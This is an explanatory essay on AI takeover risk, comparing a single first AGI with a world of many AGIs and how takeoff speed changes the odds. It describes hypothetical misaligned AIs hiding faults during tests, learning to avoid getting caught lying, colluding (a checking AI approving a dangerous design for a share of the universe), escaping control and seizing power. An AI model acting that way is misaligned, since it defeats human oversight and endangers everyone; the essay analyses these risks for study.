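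Later AGIs are central to Yudkowsky's argument. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), he estimates that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. A careful first developer would therefore only postpone the disaster. In informal discussions, however, some people who expect a fast takeoff say they worry less about the second AGI, because the first will already have destroyed the world or saved it permanently. This reasoning applies even if the first AGI is aligned.

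### Whether the second AGI would come too late

Fast takeoffs could begin at several companies at almost the same time. In spring 2026, the leading American companies were about two months apart. With leads that short, a six-month takeoff at one company would probably overlap with takeoffs at others.

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The Polarity Problem*, work out when the first AGI would end up alone. Their model has a leader that prepares an attack and a follower that prepares a defence, and both have to complete a takeoff first. The leader attacks after its takeoff time plus its attack time. The follower is safe after the lag between the two projects, plus its own takeoff time, plus its defence time. If both takeoffs last equally long, takeoff time cancels out, and the leader ends up alone if

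attack time < lag + defence time

The first row of the table uses average values from one of their examples, and the other two rows change them.

| | Lag | Attack time | Defence time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 15 days | 30 days | 3 days | Both AGIs survive |
| Attack and defence ten times faster | 15 days | 3 days | 0.3 days | The leader ends up alone |
| Lag ten times shorter as well | 1.5 days | 3 days | 0.3 days | Both AGIs survive |

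Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that takeoff time by itself does not affect how many AGIs survive. It can matter indirectly, because a fast takeoff may produce a more capable AI that needs less time to attack. Whether this changes how many AGIs survive depends on whether the follower's lag also shrinks. The size of the capability gap between the leader and the follower depends on this too.

They also give a reason to expect attackers to have the advantage at first. If a computer system has many flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find one, the defender has probably repaired a different flaw from the one the attacker found. If AGIs arrive months apart and attacks take days, their illustrative figures give at least a 92% chance that only one AGI survives. But an attack that also had to overcome armies and governments could take much longer than days.

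Even if takeoffs overlapped, humanity might not survive. MIRI expects superintelligences with different goals to cooperate and leave humans out. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI whose goal is to make staples designs a dangerous machine, and an AI whose goal is to make paperclips has the job of checking the design. The second AI approves it in return for half the universe. Everyone dies, but the second AI's goals determine what happens to that half.

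### Whether the first AGI would be the one that takes over

The first AGI may be too weak to take over, since it would be only about as capable as skilled humans. Its developer would use it to build a better one, and several generations might follow before one could defeat humanity.

Later AGIs can affect what the first one does before they exist. An AI that expected to be replaced by one with different goals might try to take over early, even if it would probably fail. A failed attempt would show people that their AI was dangerous while they could still respond.

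For this reason, MIRI's arguments are about the "first critical try", the first time people run an AI that would kill everyone if it were misaligned. In MIRI's view, this AI need not be a full superintelligence. It could be just clever enough to get onto the internet without permission and build something smarter than itself on hacked computers. People could learn from any AGIs built before that point.

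MIRI doubts that people would learn enough from them. Some problems may not appear until an AI is very capable, and an AI waiting for a chance to seize power will behave well during tests. Critics answer that AIs will probably gain power gradually, without any single decisive system, so developers can correct faults as they appear. A fast takeoff weakens this answer. If finding and fixing a serious fault takes a month, developers can do it about 120 times in a ten-year takeoff but only six times in a six-month one.

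### If the first AGI is aligned or obedient

MIRI expects the critical AI to be misaligned because developers can train an AI's behaviour but cannot directly choose or check its goals. *My AGI Threat Model* gives the example of an AI that developers penalize whenever they catch it lying. The AI may learn to avoid lying or to avoid getting caught, and its record of rewards would be the same either way.

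Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution in their 2025 book. According to Lawfare, they note that evolution favours organisms that survive and reproduce, yet humans crave ice cream and Doritos. The comparison shows that training can produce unintended goals, but not how often it would or how harmful those goals would be. Developers might also make an AGI that follows their instructions.

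| First AGI | What happens next | Later AGIs |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned | It takes over | It decides which ones exist |
| Aligned or obedient | Its owners stop everyone else from building one | Its owners decide which ones exist |
| Aligned or obedient | Other developers carry on | They could decide humanity's future |

In the second row, the result depends on who the owners are. They might prevent dangerous projects and otherwise leave people free, which could be the start of a lasting good order. Or they might make themselves dictators. Past dictators eventually died, and they needed soldiers and officials who could refuse orders. An obedient superintelligence could replace those soldiers and officials and enforce the dictator's wishes indefinitely. Humanity would survive, but nearly everyone would lose control of the future.

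An aligned superintelligence could not solve this problem by itself if its owners didn't want it solved. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* names agreements to share power after AGI among the solutions that people should not leave to a superintelligence. A company or country has much more reason to promise to share power before it knows whether it will win than after it has won.

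The forum post *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* discusses the third row. It predicts that people will use a solution to alignment to build AGIs that follow human orders. If nobody stops AGI from spreading, many people will command AGIs that can improve themselves, and whoever attacks first will probably win. Cruel people might attack while better people hoped for peace, which could end in extinction or a permanent dystopia. The post's author later decided that the first groups to control AGI would foresee this and probably try to stop the others.

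### Whether takeover would mean extinction

An AI can take over without killing everyone. It might leave people alive with no say in what happens to the world, which would still be a permanent loss of control. MIRI gives three reasons to expect extinction instead:

- **Resources.** Air, water, sunlight and human bodies are all useful for other purposes.
- **Competition.** People could build a second superintelligence with different goals.
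- **Side effects.** Machines that copy themselves could make the Earth too hot or too polluted for life within a few months.

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares of MIRI argues that people who have just built one superintelligence could build a competing one, and that killing them would be much easier than watching them closely enough to prevent it. The possibility of later AGIs is therefore part of the case for expecting extinction. However, an AI far ahead of everyone could instead destroy the world's chip factories and large computers. People would then need many years to build another superintelligence, and would be much easier to watch.

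Christiano replied in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?* that killing everyone would gain the AI very little, which he guesses is between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. This is plausible, given how little of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. Keeping the planet livable would also delay the AI's expansion, though he guesses by closer to a month than a year. An AI that cared even slightly about humans might accept these losses. He puts the chance that a takeover kills billions of people at about 50%, rather than 99%.

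An AI with no rival loses little from a month's delay. If a second AGI is three months behind, the same delay uses up a third of the first one's lead. The first AGI would therefore lose the least by sparing humanity if it were far ahead of everyone else, which is the situation the argument assumes.

People could not rely on being useful to the AI. A country can gain by trading with another that is worse at producing everything, and some people hope that a superintelligence would trade with humans for the same reason. MIRI replies that people stopped "trading" with horses once they had cars, and turned many of the surplus horses into glue. Human survival would then depend on whether the AI, or someone it dealt with, cared about people.

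The forecasts also differ on whether a takeover that killed many people would kill everyone. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt expects a large share of humanity to die but considers literal extinction unlikely. John Clark Levin (2026) expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction. He argues that people would fight back if an AI's factories were destroying their surroundings, so they would be unlikely to die passively as a side effect. Their resistance would give the AI a further reason to kill them all.

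These are guesses that depend mainly on whether training would leave a misaligned AI with some small concern for people. There is no direct evidence about that for a superintelligence, since nobody has built one. Greenblatt adds that moderate disagreements about the death toll should not change what most people do about the risk, since losing control of the world would be terrible in any case.

Extinction might also come slowly. MIRI imagines a superintelligence as at least the equal of a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as humans, and so do about 200 years of thinking every week. MIRI accepts that experiments would keep technology from advancing that quickly, but expects the AI to use tiny machines or engineered microbes, which it could test and copy quickly. If it needed large factories instead, years could pass between the arrival of superintelligence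 and an open takeover, as they do in *AI 2027*. Other developers could finish their own AGIs in those years unless the first AI found a way to stop them.

### What would still differ after extinction

Even if everyone died, the first AGI would probably build others. It might send machines to other stars, and their goals could shape a large part of the universe for billions of years. Those machines would also be later AGIs, although the first AGI would have chosen what they were like.

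Whether later AGIs matter after human extinction depends on what a person values. To someone who cares only about human survival, or about people alive today, nothing that happens after extinction matters. But someone who cares about any being that can suffer would prefer a universe of unconscious machines to one full of miserable minds. A universe of happy minds might be better still, even with no humans in it. If a second AGI would have created happier minds than the first, by these values it matters a great deal which of them took over.

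The last step of the argument therefore also has to assume either that nothing matters after humanity is gone or that every AGI likely to take over would produce an equally bad future.

### How likely the whole argument is

Each step could be plausible even if the conclusion is unlikely. The probabilities below are invented to illustrate this, and each assumes the earlier steps are true.

| Step | Invented probability | All steps so far |
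|---|---|---|
| Takeoff is fast | 50% | 50% |
| The first AGI can take over before a second exists | 50% | 25% |
| It is misaligned | 50% | 12.5% |
| It takes over | 80% | 10% |
| Humanity dies out soon afterwards | 50% | 5% |

On these numbers, the full story has a 5% chance of happening, or 10% if takeoff is fast. Someone who gave every step 90% would reach 59%, or 66% if takeoff is fast. The remaining probability includes unsafe outcomes, including dictatorships, survival under a misaligned AI and disasters caused by later AGIs.

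The broader claim, that the first AGI or its owners will decide which later AGIs exist, is more likely because it holds in more cases. Suppose that an aligned or obedient first AGI which could take over has a 50% chance of being used to stop all others. If takeoff is fast, the broader claim is then true about a third of the time:

0.5 × (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.325

The first 0.5 is the chance that the first AGI can take over before a second exists. The sum in brackets covers both the case where the first AGI is misaligned and takes over and the case where its owners stop everyone else.

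### Pivotal acts

Yudkowsky concludes that the builders of the first AGI would have to use it to prevent anyone else from building an unaligned AGI that destroys the world. He calls an act large enough to do this a pivotal act. His usual example is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. He doesn't recommend this, but offers it as a slight overestimate of how powerful the AI would have to be.

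*Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (2021) argues that restraint by a few leading companies would not be enough. Yudkowsky imagines DeepMind building AGI first and running it cautiously. Another company follows within a year, and intelligence agencies steal copies of the code. The first three owners may decide not to increase its power to a lethal level, but the fourth does. If each new owner had a 20% chance of doing this, the chance that ten owners would all refrain would be 0.8^10, or about 11%.

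MIRI adds that there is no "pivotal weak act", meaning that an AI too weak to be dangerous could not stop every other project. Any AI that could stop them could also kill everyone if it were misaligned. The first developer would therefore have to align a very powerful system within the few months or years before its rivals caught up.

Critics of pivotal acts think planning one would make the situation worse. A company that intended to disable its competitors by force would frighten them into racing harder and taking more risks. It would also need employees willing to treat the rest of the world as an enemy, and they might act rashly once they had the power. Destroying other countries' chips would look to them like an invasion, and some of them have nuclear weapons. A company could instead show governments what its AI can do and let them regulate everyone.

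The critics' alternative needs time. In a slow takeoff, governments could see several demonstrations and debate the rules, while a pivotal act would be difficult and perhaps bloody because rivals would be strong. In a takeoff lasting a few weeks, governments would hardly have time to meet, and whoever was ahead might be powerful enough to act alone.

A pivotal act would also be less necessary if people could defend themselves against later AGIs. Buterin imagines an automatic system that identifies a new disease and works out how to adjust people's immune systems to resist it. An aligned first AGI could help build such defences for everyone instead of destroying other people's chips. Yudkowsky's conclusion depends on attack remaining much easier than defence.

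### Whether to work only on the first AGI

Even someone who accepts the broader claim need not work only on the first AGI. On the invented figures, work on later AGIs would lose about a third of its expected value in a fast takeoff, because it would have about a one-in-three chance of being wasted. It could still be worthwhile if few other people were doing it. Someone who thought the first AGI had a 90% chance of settling everything would have a much stronger reason to concentrate on it, since work on later AGIs would then lose 90% of its expected value.

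Work on the first AGI has an earlier deadline than work on later ones. If developers align the first AGI, it could help align later ones, while if they fail, they might not get a second chance. This is a reason to do much of that work first, but some preparations for a world with several AGIs, such as agreements to share power, also have to be made before anyone has gained decisive power.

It is also hard to aim safety work only at the first AGI, because nobody knows who will build it. A safety method that only one company uses helps little if a rival builds AGI first. Research that any developer can use, and rules that apply to all of them, would also cover later AGIs.

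MIRI's current recommendation covers later AGIs as well as the first. MIRI wants a worldwide halt to progress toward superintelligence until developers know how to align it, and rejects the idea that the right people need to build it before the wrong ones do. As a first step, it asks governments to track advanced chips and confine advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites, so that they could shut down every frontier project if necessary.

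## Long-run risk if several AGIs exist

If nobody takes over early, people will share the world with several AGIs and whatever their owners build next. A small yearly risk of catastrophe, meaning extinction or humanity's permanent loss of control, can then add up to a large one. If the risk is 2% a year, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for 50 years is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so the chance of catastrophe is about 64%.

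| Yearly risk | Within 10 years | Within 50 years | Within 100 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 2% | 18% | 64% | 87% | 100% |
| Starts at 2%, halves every 30 years | 18% | 55% | 66% | 70% |
| Starts at 2%, halves every 10 years | 18% | 32% | 33% | 33% |

In the last row, the risk is 2% in each of the first ten years, 1% in each of the next ten, and so on. All three rows have the same risk in the first decade, so the difference between them comes entirely from how fast the risk falls afterwards. The risk also has to keep falling, because even a constant 0.1% a year adds up to 63% over a thousand years.

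Some researchers expect about as much danger as in the first row. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who used to lead a team at Anthropic, put the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70–80% in an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025. By doom he means the destruction of much of what humanity values. Spread evenly over 75 years, this is 1.6–2.1% a year.

The yearly risk could also rise as more groups become able to build a dangerous AGI. If each group has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the total risk is about 2% a year with 20 groups and 18% with 200.

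### A bad AGI in a world with good ones

Byrnes argued in 2022 that good AGIs may fail to protect the world from bad ones, though many people hope they will. In his scenario, DeepMind builds an AGI that does what it should, and a year later Meta builds an equally capable one that has the goal of killing everyone and escapes control.

His argument has two main premises. The first is that an aligned AGI, even a more capable one, could not stop a bad AGI without doing something most people would find outrageous, such as preventing Meta from building it. The second is that within years of the first AGI, a great many groups will have enough computing power to build a dangerous one, which follows from his view that a brain-like AI could run on very little hardware.

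Byrnes supports the first premise partly by comparing attack with defence. An attacker has to release a virus only once. Researchers designed a Covid-19 vaccine within days, but testing and distributing it took far longer, and an AGI would not necessarily speed up those steps. A bad AGI might also start a nuclear war by hacking early-warning systems or bribing their operators. The defender would have to protect all of these systems and people, including those in countries that do not trust it. Byrnes is unsure whether attack or defence would have the advantage in each of these areas.

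The caution of the people in charge is another obstacle. Suppose DeepMind asks its AGI how to protect the world, and the AGI answers that it should first make itself much smarter, so that it can think of new ways to destroy the world and then find defences against them. A company careful enough to have built a safe AGI would probably refuse and put the AGI back to work on cancer research. Armies and electricity companies would also hesitate to give an AGI full access to their computers, which it would need to fix all their security flaws.

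The law also limits defenders, since finding every dangerous project might require hacking into every large data centre, including secret military ones. Byrnes doubts that DeepMind's management would approve such hacking.

One reply is that a year's head start is a large advantage. The first aligned AGI could improve itself and build up industry in space without invading anyone, until no latecomer could threaten it. It could also give other developers a safe design, which most of them would accept because it saves work. Byrnes answers that even if eleven developers accepted the design, a twelfth might refuse. If each of twelve developers had a 95% chance of accepting, the chance that at least one refused would be 46%.

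Critics also point out how hard it is to kill everyone. After the first wave of a pandemic, people would isolate themselves and soldiers would guard food supplies. Byrnes replies that an AGI could combine a pandemic with blackouts and captured military drones.

Caution and the law are weaker obstacles than the advantage of attack over defence, because both can change. After a serious but survivable attack, governments would probably give a trusted AGI far more access. Byrnes's argument is therefore most worrying if the first serious attack is not survivable. He was more confident that people need to find out whether drastic action is necessary than that it is necessary.

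### The strategy-stealing assumption

Christiano gave a reason for optimism in 2019. Suppose misaligned AIs control 1% of the world's resources, and people with aligned AIs control the other 99%. We can think of those people as 99 groups, each with as many resources as the misaligned AIs. If every group can gain influence as effectively as the misaligned AIs can, people should end up with about 99% of the influence over the future.

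He calls the premise the strategy-stealing assumption. It holds that for any strategy a misaligned AI could use to gain lasting influence, a group of people with similar resources could use a comparable one. The name comes from a proof that the second player can't have a winning strategy in games where an extra move never hurts. If there were one, the first player could use it too, and both would win, which is impossible. People would not have to copy the AI's actions exactly. For example, if it builds factories in space, they can build their own.

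If the assumption holds, one misaligned AGI is not a catastrophe. The risk depends on how large a share of the world's resources misaligned AIs control, and people could keep that share small.

Christiano worries that people may not care enough about the distant future, or may hand their resources to a misaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time. Small differences in saving add up. If misaligned AIs start with 1% of all wealth and increase it by 10% a year, while people increase theirs by 8% because they consume more, the AIs overtake them after about 250 years.

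The assumption also fails if one side minds destruction more than the other. For example, a careful power might face an equally strong but ruthless one. The careful power values its own victory at 3, its rival's at 2 and mutual destruction at 0. The ruthless power values its own victory at 3 and the other two outcomes at 0. The careful power can attack, wait or surrender. An attacker has a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of destroying both. If the careful power waits, its rival gets the same choice. If neither attacks, each has an even chance of winning.

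The ruthless power would attack if it got the chance, since 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 is more than 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The careful power therefore gets

- 1.8 by attacking first
- 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 by waiting
- 2 by surrendering.

One side surrenders, even though it is as strong as its rival. If the rival were a misaligned AI whose victory was worth nothing to people, attacking first would be the better choice, even with a 40% chance of destroying everyone. If better defences cut the chance of a successful attack from 60% to 40%, both sides would do better to hold back. A balance of power among AIs is therefore more stable when attacks usually fail.

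### AIs acting together or against each other

The strategy-stealing argument counts aligned AIs as people's resources. If those AIs were secretly misaligned, power could shift away from people all at once. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AIs wouldn't need to be superintelligent to defeat humanity. AIs no more capable than humans could come to outnumber us and control more resources, and would then have the advantage if they worked together.

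To work together, the AIs would have to communicate and trust each other. Critics of the idea reply that whatever helps AIs do this would also help their human overseers. If AIs plot by email, an overseer can pretend to be an AI and ask about the plan. If an AI can prove to another AI what its goals are, it can probably prove this to people too. This reply is more convincing for AIs near human level than for superintelligences, whose proofs people might not understand.

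Rival AGIs might also fight. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that an AGI that seeks power and knows it is the first has reason to attack all potential rivals as soon as it can, since a later AGI could block its plans. Later AGIs would expect this and prepare their defences. A weak AGI might also attack early because it expects to be replaced. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* adds that it could do so because it overestimates its own strength.

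If AGIs would fight early, a long peace is evidence that the risk of catastrophe is low. Suppose attack is equally likely to be easy, with a 20% yearly risk of catastrophe, or hard, with a 0.2% yearly risk. The average risk is then about 10% a year. After ten peaceful years, the chance that attack is easy falls from 50% to about 10%, and the estimated yearly risk falls to about 2%. The estimate falls because people have better evidence that the world was safe to begin with, not because it has become safer. A new weapon or a much more capable AI could make that evidence worthless.

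### War between people who control AGIs

Even if every AGI obeyed its owner, the owners could go to war. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes an owner who orders an AGI to hide and build factories that copy themselves, underground or far from Earth if necessary. The AGI uses the factories to become smarter and better armed until it can attack successfully. Seth Herd, who wrote the post, fears that the worst people would do this first, because better people would be reluctant to turn even the Moon into an arms factory.

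One commenter objected that everyone else's resources can grow exponentially too. Hiding then helps only if the attacker grows faster and nobody notices in time. For example, if a hidden project starts with a thousandth of everyone else's resources and doubles every month, while everyone else's resources double every year, it would have to stay hidden for about 11 months to catch up.

| Months after the start | Hidden project's resources compared with everyone else's |
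|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 6 | 5% |
| 9 | 30% |
| 11 | 108% |

If the others discover the project after six months, they can probably still stop it. Five months later they may not be able to.

Another commenter thought the post contradicted itself. If the first attack wins, a well-meaning owner could also act first and prevent all later attacks. If acting first is too difficult for a well-meaning owner, it should also be difficult for a cruel one. Herd agreed that both would need the same capabilities, but expected decent people to delay using them until doing so would cause even more bloodshed.

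The more hopeful replies rely on cooperation. Each leader will have an AI adviser with superhuman judgement, which can tell them if treating the situation as a fight to the finish would be disastrous and cooperation would leave most participants better off. More AGIs could also mean a larger coalition against any aggressor. Herd conceded that nuclear deterrence might similarly become stronger with more nuclear states, because an attacker would have more countries to fear.

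But advice and deterrence work only on people who listen and have something to lose. Nuclear deterrence has had to restrain nine states, and it has had close calls, including occasions when one person refused to follow the launch procedure. If AGI keeps spreading, it will eventually reach what Herd calls "teenagers and other malcontents". Herd concludes that a handful of governments with superintelligences could probably survive for a while, but not indefinitely unless the AIs found ways to cooperate that nobody has thought of yet.

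### Losing control without a takeover

One commenter on Herd's post thought people were more likely to lose control peacefully, as AIs gained economic influence, than through war. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give the best-known account of how a peaceful loss of control could happen. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people's work. That need gives people influence even when they are not trying to use it.

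AI could remove the second reason and weaken the first, even if no AI plans a takeover. About 60% of American output pays for labour, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. If AI does nearly all work better and more cheaply, most people lose their wages and, unless someone shares the gains, their influence as consumers. A company that insists on human approval for every decision loses business to one that does not.

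Governments would also need people less. Today they rely on citizens to pay taxes, serve in the army and run the administration, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to one funded by oil revenue, which can ignore its citizens. Duvenaud, a co-author, adds that millions of unemployed people would have time to protest, and that governments might keep order by restricting their freedom.

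*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) also makes the oil comparison, and proposes taxing AI before governments lose their reason to care about citizens. It claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Oil states are better evidence that citizens lose political influence than that they become poor. Revenue from an AI tax could replace people's lost wages, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that people would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them.

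The argument about culture is more speculative. In the past, a set of beliefs that destroyed the people who held it usually disappeared with them. AIs could preserve and spread such beliefs. *Memetic Capture* (2026) treats culture as the start of the process, because people's values shape how they govern the economy and the state. Its main evidence is the effect of recommendation algorithms on politics, but researchers disagree about how large that effect has been.

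People might remain rich for a long time while having less and less say. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford basic necessities, because AIs outbid them for land and energy. Duvenaud imagines a family living happily on an acre of land until others come to see this as "criminally decadent", since the same energy could run millions of virtual minds. He compares the owners of an AI economy to the English aristocracy, who owned the land but missed out on most of the wealth of the Industrial Revolution.

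Handing decisions to AI does not necessarily mean losing control permanently. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have no realistic way left to regain their influence. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that people might keep control of what they care about without directly controlling AI, much as a patient can choose a surgeon without directing the operation.

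The main objection is that people will still own the AIs. According to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of the paper, the profits would go to human owners of capital, and governments could tax any income that AIs earned for themselves at more than 50%. A small elite would probably hold nearly all the power. The critique's rough guess is that a future in which alignment is solved but everyone still loses power is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. Presidents and chief executives could ask honest AIs whether they were about to lose control, and these leaders are few enough to reach an agreement.

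Supporters of the original argument reply that even powerful people mostly serve the institutions they lead. They imagine two competing teams of people and AIs. One tells its AIs to make the team as powerful as possible, and the other tells its AIs to do the same while keeping people in charge. The first team wins, but its people no longer control the team.

How quickly the first team wins depends on how much human control slows the second team's growth. If the second team grows one percentage point a year more slowly, its size relative to the first halves in about 70 years, which leaves time to agree on rules. If it grows ten percentage points more slowly, the halving takes about seven years. Both teams may survive if the larger one can't destroy the smaller one.

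Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of gradual loss of control include plenty of feedback that makes matters worse but none that makes them better. People who are losing their jobs and influence tend to organize, and their opponents organize in turn. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause upheaval before the AI arrives. Resistance could stop this loss of control, but it could also lead to conflict that makes governments restrict people's freedom.

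People may lose influence to other people before they lose it to AIs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AIs before they compete with autonomous AIs. This fits the objection that power will at first concentrate among people. A small elite could still lose control later, but it would be better able to protect itself than everyone else was.

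It is also unclear when to act. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests leaving much of the work until later, because people will be able to watch the problem develop and use better AI to solve it. Researchers interviewed for CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026) think we should prepare now. Waiting makes sense only if voters and courts can still change course once the problem is obvious. A gradual loss of control makes that less likely every year, so this danger could grow with time even if the risk of war fell.

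### One AGI or many

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that humanity is safer with many superintelligences than with one. Suppose each has a 10% chance of being aligned. If a single one takes over, humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome. If there are many, about a tenth will be on humanity's side. People could also gain some influence by joining coalitions, as small states do. The main exception is a long war between AIs, in which people could die as bystanders. If such wars are likely enough, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that a single superintelligence could be safer.

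The example works best if the AIs turn out aligned or misaligned independently. If each of ten AGIs independently has a 10% chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is 65%. But developers use similar training methods, and if all ten succeed or fail together, the chance is still 10%. Even one aligned AGI might not be enough if the other nine cooperated against it.

Most of the risk from a single AGI also comes at once, while a world with many AGIs faces some risk every year. If a single AGI carried a 90% risk, a world with many AGIs and a steady risk of 2% a year would take about 114 years to reach the same total. If the risk from a single AGI were 40%, it would take only about 25 years. If the yearly risk started at 2% and halved every decade, the total would never reach 40%. Having many AGIs is therefore a good way to avoid a large immediate risk, but it remains safer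 in the long run only if the yearly risk falls.

### What could make the danger fall

**Defensive technology** makes attacks less likely to succeed and so less tempting. Attackers have an advantage while a system has many flaws, but this can change as defenders spend more. Suppose an attacker finds ten of a system's flaws at random. If the defenders have already fixed 90% of all flaws, there is a 65% chance that at least one of the ten still works. If they have fixed 99%, the chance is about 10%.

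This kind of defence takes a lot of resources because it has to cover nearly everything. AIs would also need deep access to armies, hospitals and power grids, which would make a takeover much easier if those AIs were misaligned. Better defences against viruses and hackers would do little to stop people from gradually losing influence.

**Monitoring** could find hidden projects while they are still small. Herd discusses a coalition of AGIs that would watch everyone, perhaps with encryption that protects privacy, but doesn't know whether such encryption is possible. A commenter replied that nobody should be more than 70% confident that it would work technically. Monitoring would also have trouble reaching failed states and criminal groups, and voters would hate it.

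Controlling chips would intrude less on people's lives. Another commenter proposed chips that stop working unless an international body regularly issues them new one-time certificates. Stolen chips would be of little use, because the thief couldn't renew the certificates. But countries would have to stop improving chips and phase out the unrestricted ones already in use. Better software would also weaken the controls. If AI became 2.5 times as efficient every year, a project that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 100 in five years.

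**Agreements** could make attacking less attractive by promising everyone a share of the gains. AI could make the world so much richer that even a small share would be worth more than most countries have today. The countries with AGI could then jointly stop it from spreading. This would be easiest with few participants, but everyone else would have to trust a small group with enormous power. Each member would also have reason to cheat if it thought it could win outright.

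Agreements could also slow a gradual loss of control. Kulveit and colleagues want governments to track AI's share of the economy and how many major company decisions AIs make. Countries could then agree to keep people in charge of certain decisions. Any country that did this alone would fall behind, so an agreement would have to include all the main competitors. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

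**A late and lawful concentration of power** would be the most far-reaching option. Once researchers understood alignment better, governments could agree to put all the most dangerous AI under one joint authority, restrained by courts and elections. This differs from a pivotal act, in which the first developer stops everyone else by force. Herd hopes for something in between, in which a government with the first AGI would declare a worldwide halt, share the benefits and quietly sabotage foreign projects, and eventually hand power to an AI with good values.

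A joint authority would also be a gamble, because it could become a dictatorship or rely on an AI with subtly wrong goals. Even a well-meaning one could make mistakes that nobody could correct. A commenter on Herd's post pointed out that nobody at the start of the Industrial Revolution foresaw climate change.

Waiting to concentrate power can make doing so safer, but catastrophe could also occur during the wait. Suppose concentrating power today would carry a 40% risk of catastrophe but end all further danger if it succeeded. If ten years of research would cut that risk to 10%, and waiting carried a 2% risk of catastrophe each year, the total risk would fall to about 26%. If the research cut the risk only to 30%, the total would be about 43%, slightly worse than acting today.

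## How takeoff speed changes the expected outcome

A fast takeoff makes an early takeover by one actor more likely, while a slow takeoff makes it more likely that people end up living with many AGIs. Both outcomes are dangerous, so a fair comparison has to count both dangers at each speed.

### Adding up the dangers

For a given takeoff speed, the chance of catastrophe is

risk = d × m + (1 − d) × s

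Here d is the chance that one actor becomes able to take over early, m is the chance of catastrophe if that happens, and s is the long-run risk if it doesn't. The numbers in the table are invented.

| | d | m | Risk if s is 20% | Risk if s is 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | 70% | 40% | 34% | 40% |
| Slow takeoff | 20% | 20% | 20% | 36% |

For example, the 34% is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.2.

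A fast takeoff is 14 percentage points more dangerous than a slow one when s is 20%, but only 4 points more dangerous when s is 40%. If s is above 48%, a slow takeoff is more dangerous, because it leads to a world of many AGIs 80% of the time, compared with 30% for a fast takeoff. An s of 40% is not extreme, since a yearly risk of 2% adds up to 33% even if it halves every ten years.

The result depends just as much on m. If m were 20% in a fast takeoff too, and s were also 20%, the risk would be 20% at both speeds. Speed would still affect whether anyone could take over early, but an early takeover would be no more dangerous than the alternative.

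Published guesses for d are rare. In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill estimates the chance that some country gains a decisive strategic advantage, assuming no AI takes over first. He puts it at 90% if AI fully automates AI research by 2027, 75% if by 2035 and 60% if by 2045. These figures vary by arrival date, not takeoff speed, but Forethought expects a slower takeoff if AGI comes later, partly because AI will probably automate software research before chip production, and automating chip production improves AI more slowly.

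### Why speed may affect the danger of an early takeover

Safety researchers don't yet know what form AGI will take, so some of their work may turn out to be useless. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think safety work could become several times as valuable during a slow takeoff, when researchers can see what they have to make safe. They expect public concern to have an even larger effect. If people saw the danger as imminent, support for safety work might exceed support for work on climate change, and the total amount of safety work could become perhaps hundreds of times larger.

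A slower takeoff could also let researchers get more help from AI. According to Forethought, the most promising ways to prevent an AI takeover use weaker, trusted AIs to monitor stronger ones, help train them, protect important computers and work on alignment. Rapid progress makes this harder. Suppose people need six months to decide whether to trust a model, so the trusted model is always six months behind the newest one. If capability doubles every six months, the newest model is twice as capable as the one supervising it. If progress is ten times as fast, the newest model is about 1,000 times as capable.

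Warnings are also more useful if people have time to act on them. Suppose AIs start plotting against people at one level of capability but could succeed only at a level 16 times higher, which is four doublings away. If capability doubled every six months, developers would have two years to study the plotting and test remedies, but at ten times that pace they would have about ten weeks.

A slow takeoff doesn't remove what MIRI calls the first critical try, but the extra time helps if the faults of dangerous AIs also appear in weaker ones. Developers can find out whether they do only by looking for those faults in weaker AIs.

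Takeoff speed may also affect the risk of a human coup. Mia Taylor, who wrote the Forethought note with MacAskill, guesses that a dominant United States would face a coup risk of about 22% if AI automated AI research by 2027, 10% if by 2035 and 7% if by 2045. She thinks that a slower takeoff gives some protection against coups, and that the world will be better prepared later regardless of takeoff speed.

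### How a slow takeoff could make matters worse

Years of living with capable AI could also make people careless. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, a forum post that weighs both sides, says people are more likely to come to dismiss warnings as alarmist than to treat AI as cautiously as nuclear power. Every year without a disaster looks like evidence that none will happen. People may also stop checking what AI tells them, just as few people check a calculator by hand, and a society that depends on AI will be reluctant to switch it off.

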